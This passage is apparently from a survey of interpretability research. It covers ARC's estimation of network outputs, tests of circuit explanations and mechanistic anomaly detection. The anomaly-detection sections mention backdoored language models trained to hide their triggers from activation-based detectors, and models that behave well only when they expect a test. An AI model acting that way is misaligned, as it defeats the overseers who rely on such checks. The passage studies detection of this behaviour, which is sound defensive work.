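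ARC's clearest results are for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons with *n* neurons in every layer and random, normally distributed weights. Each input consists of *n* independent numbers from a standard normal distribution. The task is to estimate the average of each output over such inputs for a given set of weights, without running the network.

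The method passes a description of the whole input distribution through the layers. For example, a neuron might receive 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂. The variance of this sum is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so the sum also follows a standard normal distribution. The neuron outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If a second neuron has the same average output, then twice the first output minus the second averages 2 × 0.399 − 0.399 = 0.399, however the two neurons are related.

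If a third neuron, one layer later, receives this combination and again replaces negative values with 0, its average output depends on the combination's variance, which in turn depends on how the first two neurons vary together. The average also depends on the exact shape of the combination's distribution, which is no longer normal.

Cumulants are statistics that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far a distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates how each layer's weights and activation function change them. It tracks cumulants up to a chosen order *K*, ignores nearly everything above that, and returns the means at the last layer. A sum of many weakly related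 terms is close to normal, so in a wide network the low-order cumulants contain most of the relevant information.

ARC proposed cumulant propagation in 2022, but the obvious version isn't accurate enough. As the network gets wider, the covariance between two different neurons typically shrinks like 1/√*n*, while a neuron's own variance doesn't shrink. More generally, cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once are much larger than the others, so Wu and colleagues added corrections to treat them more exactly. The mean squared error then fell in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ in wide networks, whereas without the corrections it stopped falling as the width grew.

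Sampling takes about 1/ε² runs to reach a mean squared error of order ε², and each run takes on the order of *n*² operations. Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm reaches the same error *n* times faster:

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2} \qquad\qquad \text{cumulant propagation: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as *n* grows and that the activation functions are polynomials. The faster running time requires a precise target, with ε² at most of order 1/*n*². For looser targets, the paper proves only that a simpler version of the method matches sampling. The error is averaged over random weights, so the method could do much worse on some individual networks.

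Constant factors, which the theorem leaves out, matter at realistic widths. Wu and colleagues tested networks up to 256 neurons wide, with the activation function from the example above, and used the average of about 17 billion samples as the true value. At width 256 with two hidden layers, their best versions matched the accuracy of sampling with about a thousandth of the arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they needed between a hundredth and a tenth as much arithmetic as sampling. With eight, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. The algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, which ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to code that nobody has seriously optimised for the hardware.

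### Events too rare to sample

The gains are larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the final activation function with one that returns 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that this input exceeds 3. Their algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network.

A sample of 5,695 is useless for estimating probabilities well below one in 5,695. Most samples of that size contain no event, and the few that contain one overestimate its probability so badly that guessing zero does better on average. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30% for probabilities of about two in a million. It beat sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities fell to about two in a hundred million. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's Jacob Hilton reported that methods that use a model's internals had also beaten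 naive sampling in ARC's earlier work on such problems.

Ordinary training relies on sampled inputs, so it may never include a disastrous event that happens once in ten million cases. Training on a mechanistic estimate could account for the event without sampling it. As a first test, Wu and colleagues used this method to train a small network to imitate a random one. The small network learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training.

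That shortfall may arise because the method's guarantees cover only random weights, which is its main limitation. Training can create dependencies among particular groups of neurons that show up only in high-order cumulants, which the algorithm ignores. ARC compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The missing inductive step is a way to update the estimator after each round of training, perhaps with advice about which high-order cumulants to track. In 2025 ARC reported the closest result so far, which is substantial but partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights had been trained.

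Estimation for deep networks is also an open problem, even when the weights are random. In 2026 ARC launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, with at least $100,000 in prizes, and submissions closed on 17 October. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the networks in the first phase were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, and those in the second were 1,024 wide and 16 deep. The networks in both phases are much deeper than those on which Wu and colleagues clearly beat sampling.

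### Trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC has had to limit its work on trained networks to very small ones. Its *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple, precisely defined task. Those ARC has studied most read a sequence of normally distributed numbers one at a time and give the position of the second largest. ARC considers such a network fully understood if ARC can estimate its accuracy mechanistically and the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network.

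The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 parameters and two hidden neurons. It reads two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and gives the position of the smaller. The difference between its two output scores is

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

The positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ take different values in six wedge-shaped regions of the plane. In four regions, the larger coefficient is always on the side that gives the right answer. The other two contain the line where the numbers are equal, and there the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. The network therefore makes mistakes only in two slivers beside that line. Together they span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 6.28 radians, so the error rate is about 1 in 13,000.

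This agrees with the measured rate. The calculation takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. ARC counts 14 bits of surprise for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in the first four regions, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers the total of 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation in training, so this network passes.

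Checking regions one by one doesn't scale, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. ARC studied a network with 32 parameters that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. It used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and the resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. This network is the largest that ARC believes it "more-or-less" understands.

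The next network ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 hidden neurons. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of the neurons approximately compute, and several of them track the maximum of the numbers so far with one number left out. These values are useful for the task because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest and the new maximum is the second largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that has 22 hidden neurons and is right 99% of the time.

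ARC has found only part of the trained network's mechanism. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that are hard to analyse this way, and ARC hasn't dealt with the errors in its approximations, so it can't say how often the mechanism gives the right answer. ARC invited others to produce an estimate that matches sampling for this network and also on average over copies with noise added to the weights, since an estimate for a single network could be close by chance. It would regard success as a major breakthrough.

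Several people attempted the challenge. One found that removing almost any neuron greatly reduces the network's accuracy, and that the network seems to encode the answer in two different ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. ARC responded by asking for an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in runs.

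In the discussion below *Returning to ARC*, which announced his return as executive director, Paul Christiano (2026) wrote that ARC still could not fully explain even the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. A commenter claimed to have solved the 432-parameter network, using code in a private repository. The commenter's summary gives an accuracy of 0.953019 "from the weights" and the same figure from sampling. Sampling has random error, so a match to six decimal places suggests that both numbers came from the same inputs. In that case, the result would break down the observed errors without predicting how many there are. The summary also omits the comparison ARC had asked for, with sampling over noisy copies of the network.

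### Whether the usual reason covers a new input

A good explanation of typical behaviour could also help detect anomalies on single inputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to check whether the reason for a model's usual behaviour also accounts for its behaviour on a new input. In ARC's version, one explains why the model does well on trusted inputs, then applies the same explanation to the new input. If the explanation no longer predicts a good result, the input is an anomaly, even if the output looks normal.

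Christiano expects such an explanation of a chess program to yield a lower chance of winning in games where the program isn't trying to win, because the mechanisms that usually lead to a win would be missing. The output would be only this lower probability, not a statement that the program had stopped trying.

Nobody can yet produce explanations of this kind for a language model, so the existing tests use simpler substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group (such as Alice) and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another (such as Bob). They then trained detectors on each model's activations for easy Alice-type questions, and tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-type questions from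 a set of harder ones with unfamiliar names.

The score was the probability that a random Bob-type question looks more anomalous than a random Alice-type one, so guessing would give 0.5. In the easier of two settings, where detectors could also use the unlabelled test questions, the best detector averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Detectors did well on arithmetic, but their average scores on Llama's other tasks were all below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

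In an earlier version of the task, every normal prompt had the name Alice and every faulty one had Bob. When Johnston and colleagues introduced 16 names of each type, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed the same on every task except modular addition. The detectors had probably owed some of their earlier success to recognising a name, which reveals little about how the model reached its answer.

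A newer method, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), gets closer to the original question. It makes many small changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input moves. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, their losses should move together. The method flags a test input if its loss doesn't move with the loss on any of a small set of trusted inputs.

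The main test used backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger in the input. For image classifiers, the method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences across seven attacks and four datasets, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. In language models, the method detected several kinds of backdoor almost perfectly, even when the models were trained to hide the backdoor from methods that inspect activations.

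This supports the claim that one can detect a change of mechanism without knowing the trigger much better than the 2025 results do. But inputs that move together needn't share a mechanism in every respect, and the method doesn't show what the mechanism is. It also flags attacked images and inputs from unfamiliar distributions, so a new but harmless kind of request might set it off. ARC researchers list false alarms among the objections that worry them most.

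### Facts about the world

In AlgZoo, the task and the input distribution both have exact mathematical definitions, so in principle everything about a network's accuracy has a mathematical explanation. This is not true of language models, and David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher at ARC until January 2025, thinks the programme is most likely to fail on this point. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually occurred together in its training text. The reasons for that lie in American history and can't be found by analysing the weights, so an explanation of the model has to accept such regularities as brute facts.

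It is hard to decide which regularities in the data an explanation may leave unexplained. One regularity is that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. If an explanation could accept that as a brute fact too, it would miss a model that behaves well only because it expects a test. Explaining as much as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a model may know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that tried to reduce both facts to gravity would spend its effort on physics the model never learned, and might run out of time before it reached anything to do with deception. Matolcsi knew of no plan for directing the search to the right facts, and put the chance that the full programme would work at about zero.

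ARC used to expect that it would have to accept some logical facts as brute facts too, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. In 2026, an ARC researcher replied to Matolcsi that ARC now intends to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation and to accept brute facts only about the data. One would first learn facts about the input distribution, then take them as given and explain mechanistically what the network does.

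The reply is that the method should prefer simple facts when choosing what to assume about the data. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple to state. The claim that a certain model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method would not assume it. It would have to derive the good behaviour from simpler facts and the network's computation, and the derivation should show whether the behaviour depends on the model being tested.

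Under this proposal, a conditional explanation would name the distribution *D* and also list the facts about *D* that it assumes. If the data changed, one could check which of those facts no longer held and keep the analysis of the computation. But the proposal still needs a way to find the right facts. Another ARC researcher had earlier conceded to Matolcsi that no realistic application can avoid this problem, because any model worth worrying about learns from real-world data.

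Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes the work of ARC's researchers obsolete. Those goals include separating facts about the environment from the workings of the model. Christiano thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. ARC expects it can test its answer to Matolcsi quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. So far, it has explained trained networks in these settings only up to about 32 parameters.

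## Experiments that find where a mechanism holds

Researchers test an explanation by running interventions on many inputs and looking for a boundary between the inputs where it succeeds and those where it fails, because nobody can yet derive a language model's behaviour from its weights.

### Linking inputs that can swap values

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with four steps:

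1. Choose a task, and keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Take a variable from the proposed algorithm and find a place in the network that might store it.
3. Swap the stored value between every pair of inputs, in both directions. Link two inputs if the model gives the predicted answer both times, then look for a large group with links between at least 98% of its pairs.
4. Train a classifier to recognise members of the group, and try it on new inputs.

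The first step is there because the proposed algorithm always gives the right answer. If the model gets an input wrong, it disagrees with the algorithm before any swap, and the test would count the model's error as a failure of the explanation.

Finding the largest fully linked group takes too long in general, so Li and colleagues use a greedy search. It starts separately from each of the ten inputs with the most links and keeps adding the input that leaves the group most densely linked, until any addition would push the density below 98%. The largest resulting group is the "target bucket". The search can then run again on the remaining inputs, and any left over form a last bucket. Pîslar and colleagues built the groups for their combined causal models similarly, but their groups were lists of inputs. The classifier turns such a list into a rule that applies to untested inputs.

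A pair is linked only if the swap succeeds in both directions, so the share of linked pairs is usually lower than the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If 90% of swaps succeed and success in one direction is independent of success in the other, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs are linked.

### Two regimes behind a score of 0.78

The simplest of their three tests is a logic task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to read six tokens and evaluate

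$$o_5 = (o_1 \wedge o_2) \vee o_3$$

Here *o*₁ and *o*₂ are each true when a particular pair of tokens differs, and *o*₃ is true when another pair matches. Each is true half the time, and the model was right on 99.7% of test inputs. The researchers began with a deliberately crude explanation whose only variable was the answer, *o*₅. Using distributed alignment search, they found a near-perfect match where the model gives its output, and an earlier site in layer 7 with an IIA of about 0.78.

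Bucketing at the earlier site separated the inputs by the value of *o*₄ (*o*₁ ∧ *o*₂), which is false in the target bucket and true in the other. In the target bucket, the answer therefore equals *o*₃, so a site that stores only *o*₃ looks as if it stores the answer.

A calculation supports this reading. If the site stores exactly *o*₃, then after a swap the network combines the source's *o*₃ with the base's *o*₄, while the explanation predicts the source's answer. These answers match whenever the source's *o*₃ is true, which is half the time. When it is false, they match only if *o*₄ is the same in both inputs, which has probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 ≈ 0.81, close to the measured 0.78. A site with no effect on the output would score about 0.53, the probability that two random inputs have the same answer.

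Li and colleagues then made *o*₄ a separate variable and repeated the process. They found one site that matched *o*₄ almost perfectly and an earlier one that matched it partially. At the earlier site, bucketing picked out inputs with *o*₁ false. They then searched for the remaining variables and found *o*₃ and *o*₁ at the two sites that had matched only partially. They conclude that the network computes the formula above and not the equivalent (*o*₁ ∨ *o*₃) ∧ (*o*₂ ∨ *o*₃). The near-perfect match for *o*₄ is good evidence for this, since the alternative never computes *o*₄. A direct comparison would also include a search for the alternative's intermediate values.

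The high scores inside the buckets are weaker evidence. When *o*₄ is true, the answer is true whatever *o*₃ is, so every swap within that bucket should leave the answer unchanged, and a site with no effect would score 100%. In the bucket with *o*₄ false, such a site would score only 50%, so a high score there shows that the site matters. The second round has the same weakness, because if *o*₁ is false for every input in a bucket, so is *o*₄, and swapping *o*₄ should change nothing.

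### When a swap predicts no change

This weakness is more serious in a test of factual recall. Llama-3.1-8B completed prompts such as "People in Paris speak", and Li and colleagues trained a variant of distributed alignment search to isolate a city's language from its country, continent, time zone and coordinates. The IIA on held-out data was only 14.3%, and only about 10% of pairs were linked. Bucketing still found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. Cities with other languages went into a leftover bucket with a very low IIA. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features reproduced the buckets with 90% accuracy.

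The researchers conclude that the part of the activations they isolated preserves a few coarse language groups but does not represent language in general. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should leave the answer as "English". Swaps that had no effect at all would therefore still succeed between cities with the same language and fail between cities with different ones, which is the pattern in the buckets. The 98% is also to be expected, because the search keeps a group only if at least 98% of its pairs have links. Showing that the explanation works for some cities would require a group that mixes languages and in which swaps change the answer as predicted.

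### Questions about items in a list

The most informative of the three tests concerns entity binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things in a text belong together. The prompt lists ten facts, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then asks who filled one of the containers. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct gets more than 98% of these questions right. According to the positional explanation, the model finds the list position of the item the question is about, stores that position, and uses it to retrieve the name. If an experimenter copies the position "2" into a run where the question is about item 7, the model should give the name from item 2.

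Li and colleagues tried all swaps among 512 correctly answered prompts and could link 24% of the pairs. The target bucket consisted mainly of questions about the first three items and the last one, and most questions about items 4 to 9 fell outside it. A classifier given only the item's position learned this rule, and the prompts it selected had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90%, with links between 81% of pairs. A classifier that used features from inside the model selected prompts with an IIA of 98% and links between 97% of pairs.

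Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged can't account for this. If questions about the four positions are equally common, three quarters of the swaps among them should change the answer.

The position rule is less accurate but works better as a written condition, because a reader can apply it by looking at the prompt. Applying the feature-based rule requires running the model and examining its activations, and a reader learns little from it about what the accepted prompts have in common. A classifier can also score higher by accepting fewer prompts, so a fair comparison has to include the share of prompts each classifier accepts.

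### What takes over in the middle of the list

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) had already found this pattern in *Mixing Mechanisms* by plotting the results of swaps for each position in lists of 20 items. Position controlled the answer near the ends of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. They identified two other mechanisms that contribute there.

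To tell the mechanisms apart, the experimenters designed pairs of prompts for which each mechanism predicts a different answer. Suppose that in the base prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The experimenters copy the activations at the last word of the source prompt into the base run.

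| Mechanism | What the copied activations store | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The question is about the second item | jam |
| Lexical | The question is about Ann | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The model needs the reflexive mechanism because attention reaches only earlier words. In "Tim loves tea", the model can't record at "Tim" that "tea" comes later, so the lexical mechanism can't find "Tim" from the question "Who loves tea?". The reflexive mechanism instead uses a pointer to "Tim" that the model has already worked out from later words.

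In this design "pie" is also the source's answer, so the copied activations might contain the finished answer rather than a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this with sources whose answer, such as "cod", appeared nowhere in the base prompt. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied activations at the usual layer, but it did when they copied them one layer later. The activations at the usual layer must therefore hold something that works only if the word is in the prompt.

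Which mechanism takes over depends on where the answer appears in its item. In items with three entities, the model relied on the reflexive mechanism if the answer came first, on the lexical one if it came last, and on both if it was in the middle. The positional signal remained but became less precise, so many answers came from items close to the one it indicated.

Their combined account gives item *i* the score

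$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to positions *i_P*, *i_L* and *i_R*, respectively. The lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of a single item. The positional term is a bell curve whose width σ changes with the position. The researchers fitted the weights and widths to the model's average answers after swaps, using 70% of the 8,000 combinations of the three positions, and kept the rest for validation and testing.

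The combined account scored 0.95 on average for Gemma-2-2B, on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. An account with only an exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for giving every item the same probability. A blurred positional signal alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on where the answer stood in its item, so much of the improvement comes from the blur rather than the two added mechanisms. The scores compare probabilities averaged over 150 swaps, so 0.95 is not the share of individual answers that the account predicts.

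The mixture of mechanisms appeared in all nine models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters. It also remained when there was some filler text between the items. But the lexical mechanism weakened as the filler grew. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal was almost absent for the first half of the list, apart from the first item. A claim that includes the fitted weights therefore needs a condition on length.

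Li and colleagues narrow the inputs that a simple explanation covers, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues add to the explanation without narrowing the inputs. Bucketing is quicker when nobody knows where the failures are, but it doesn't explain the items in the middle. Those items also matter in studies of circuits. Rai and colleagues found that a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

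### The IOI circuit on altered prompts

Before anyone searched for regions automatically, researchers tested an explanation's limits by changing the prompts by hand. Nainani and colleagues did this for Wang and colleagues' indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Their "DoubleIO" prompts add a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so the right answer appears twice, as it does in some of Wang and colleagues' own passages. In their "TripleIO" prompts, it appears three times. The three-step procedure should fail on both kinds of prompt.

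The original circuit did not fail. It even outperformed the full model, as these average logit differences show.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The circuit succeeded because of the test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with averages. In the original circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive information only from the second "John", because no other name repeats in the original prompts. The test therefore removes the information that "Mary" repeats too, so the circuit suppresses "John" every time and gets the right answer. This doesn't happen in the full model, where one of the S-Inhibition Heads divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

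Nainani and colleagues then searched for the circuits the model uses on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. These circuits recovered about 77% of the model's logit difference. The claim that these heads do the task therefore extends to the altered prompts, but the claims about their connections and the three-step procedure do not. One early head partly explains how the model chooses between two repeated names. It attends mostly to whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is the right answer.

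In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each of the original IOI prompts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right name came before or after the other name at the start of the sentence. One Name Mover Head works in both groups but receives very different signals. When the right name comes second, several heads mark it as something like "second item in a parallel pair", and the Name Mover Head responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, the Name Mover Head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. The grouping doesn't depend on the descriptions. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by template wording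 instead.

Wang and colleagues' 87% is an average over both name orders, and a high average can hide such a division. Rai and colleagues showed this with tasks that clearly use different mechanisms. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on arithmetic had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and one found on entity binding scored 0.12 on arithmetic. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, but it had only combined connections from both.

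### Arithmetic from many partial rules

A mechanism can also consist of many small parts that each apply to some inputs. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, in which neurons in the later perceptrons produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation.

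Many of these neurons respond to a recognisable pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number in the sum falls in a certain range or is even. For 226 − 68, many neurons together raise the logit of 158, and no single one determines the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the important neurons to a type of heuristic. To be assigned, a neuron needed an overlap of more than 60% between the prompts that activated it and the prompts that the heuristic covers.

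Here each part has its own testable condition on inputs. The researchers disabled all neurons for one type of heuristic, then compared accuracy on prompts that fit the heuristic with accuracy on prompts that did not. Accuracy on the fitting prompts fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%, and it usually fell less on the others. The drop is only partial because other heuristics support the same answer and many neurons stay inactive on some prompts that fit their pattern.

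The circuit came from prompts that the model got right, but Nikankin and colleagues also examined 50 that it got wrong. Slightly more neurons applied to these than to prompts it got right, although the researchers had expected too few heuristics to apply. In total, the neurons supported the right answer slightly less when the model was wrong. The account therefore gives a plausible reason for errors but does not predict which sums the model will get wrong.

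Later papers explain these patterns differently. According to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position in repeating cycles, and add mainly by using these features. Replacing activations with their positions on the fitted helix preserved much of the original effect. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order did not, so the result can't be explained by the helix being flexible enough to fit anything. Neurons that respond to ranges or to even numbers could get their input from such a helix, so the two accounts may describe different steps. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) instead attributes errors to imprecise attention in tasks with many similar tokens, and its formula matches observed error rates in several such tasks. Nikankin and colleagues used prompts of only four tokens,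 so both accounts of errors could be right for the inputs they cover.

### Choosing the region after seeing the results

One objection to bucketing is that an explanation will always do well on the remaining inputs if researchers may discard those on which it fails. Statisticians call this circular analysis or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of researchers who find that a treatment has no overall effect on some neurons, then split the neurons by their initial activity. The treatment now seems to increase activity in the less active neurons and decrease it in the more active ones, but random fluctuation alone can produce this pattern.

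The damage depends on how strong the real pattern is. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated an algorithm that divides data into regions with similar values, then computed an ordinary 90% confidence interval for the average in a chosen region. The interval contained the true average only 36% of the time when there was no real pattern, 89% with a moderate pattern, and 91% with a strong one.

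The entity-binding bucket is probably not due to chance alone. If 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were linked at random, the largest fully linked group would probably have seven or eight members, whereas the bucket's questions about four of the ten positions make up about 200 prompts. But real links are never random in this way. The English-speaking cities formed a large group because they share an answer, so a bucket can be far too big to be due to chance without being evidence for the mechanistic explanation.

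Rai and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, with random groups of prompts. They grouped prompts by which connections in the model contributed to the answer, without testing whether a circuit explained the answer. They then found a circuit for each of these groups and for each random group. In seven cases, earlier tests had shown that the circuit for each of two kinds of prompt did not work for the other kind. Grouping by connections produced circuits that clearly matched the two kinds in four of these cases and weakly matched them in a fifth. Random grouping showed a boundary between the kinds in two. In the other cases, where at least one circuit worked for both kinds, grouping by connections was not consistently better than random grouping. Dividing the data can therefore create some apparent structure, so a study that reports regions should compare them with random ones.

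A researcher can answer the basic form of the objection by fixing the alignment and the rule for the region, then testing both on inputs that were not used to choose either. The classifier matters because of this test. The position rule's 90% IIA on unseen prompts is evidence, whereas the 98% inside the original bucket only reflects the search's threshold. Once the rule and the intervention distribution are fixed, sampled tests can also give a confidence bound on the failure rate, as in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026).

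The researcher has to split the inputs rather than the pairs. Each of the 512 prompts belongs to 511 of the 130,816 pairs, so a random split of the pairs would put nearly every prompt on both sides. The held-out inputs also no longer provide a fair test if they influence later choices. In an experiment in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), an analyst used the same held-out set to select variables and to test the resulting classifier, and the test overstated the classifier's accuracy. Repeated bucketing, as in the logic task, can have the same problem because each round depends on the results of the previous one. Researchers need new inputs for each round or a method designed for reusing held-out data, such as the one that paper proposes.

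Even a clean held-out test covers only new inputs of the same kind, so it does not establish that the position rule works for another template or a longer list. It also can't fix a test whose swaps should leave the answer unchanged, because new English-speaking cities will pass as easily as the old ones. Scoring separately the swaps that should change the answer fixes that problem.

### The inputs the model got wrong

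Testing on held-out inputs also can't show whether an explanation holds where the model makes mistakes if researchers have removed those prompts from the held-out set too. In the entity-binding test, these are fewer than 2% of prompts, so removing them can hardly change the overall score, but an explanation can fail on nearly all of them without anyone noticing.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's errors as well as its correct answers. On the IOI task, they compared GPT-2 Small with Wang and colleagues' circuit and three circuits found by automatic methods, replacing everything outside each circuit with averages. The circuits chose the same name as the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit matched 15.2% of the errors.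 In one large sample, the model made 225 errors in 26,000 prompts. At that error rate, Wang and colleagues' circuit would still agree with the model on about 98.8% of prompts overall.

Part of the gap could arise because the model's errors are often near-ties, which a small disturbance can reverse. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with right answers that were equally close. The gap became much smaller in several multiple-choice settings, but it remained for every IOI circuit they tested. The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain the gap either. On one set of science questions, 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, yet the circuit matched 80% of the model's right answers and 54% of its wrong ones.

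For IOI, attention heads that the circuit leaves out accounted for much of what it failed to explain. Restoring 63 pairs of a head and a word position raised the share of matched errors from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while agreement on right answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did worse, and so did shifting the scores towards the wrong name. The researchers traced some of these errors step by step. In one, a restored head changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads, and the model answers "Courtney" instead of "Sara".

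A region found after removing errors therefore has the extra condition that the model answers correctly. Nobody can check this condition on a new input without already knowing the answer, and it excludes the model's errors, which are the cases people most want explained. To cover errors, an explanation has to predict which wrong answer the model will give. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' account of entity binding might do this, because the blurred positional signal it describes suggests that wrong answers tend to come from neighbouring items. Researchers could test this on the prompts that bucketing discards in its first step.

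## Testing a conditional claim by sampling and by searching for failures

Once a claim fixes its input distribution, its intervention distribution and its tolerance, a clean set of random tests puts a limit on its failure rate. Suppose a researcher draws *n* independent tests and the explanation passes them all. If the true failure rate is ε, this happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the ε at which that probability falls to 5%:

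$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \varepsilon \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand tests with no failures therefore put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, and a million put it at 0.0003%. One failure in a thousand tests raises the 0.3% bound to about 0.47%.

The same rule applies to other comparisons with random draws. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beats all 100. For any one circuit, that gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the share of random sets that would do as well.

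A million tests without a failure bound the failure rate at 3 in a million. The IOI templates can form roughly a hundred million sentences, so the explanation could still fail on about 300 of them. Lowering the bound to one in a billion, the rate at which the dormant branch described earlier acts, would take about 3 billion tests without a failure.

### Changing everything that should not matter

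Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) was an early general method for testing an explanation on a distribution. It simultaneously changes everything inside the network that, according to the explanation, should not affect the behaviour.

Suppose that, according to an explanation, one component checks whether the first number in the input is greater than 3, another checks the second number, and a third combines the results with "or". The first check gives the same result for (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). If the explanation is right, the first component's activation on one input can replace its activation on the other. The method makes such replacements at every step back to the input, choosing at random among all inputs that are equivalent under the explanation. Components with no role in the explanation get their activations from unrelated inputs. One test combined activations from up to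 51 inputs in a single run. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these replacements.

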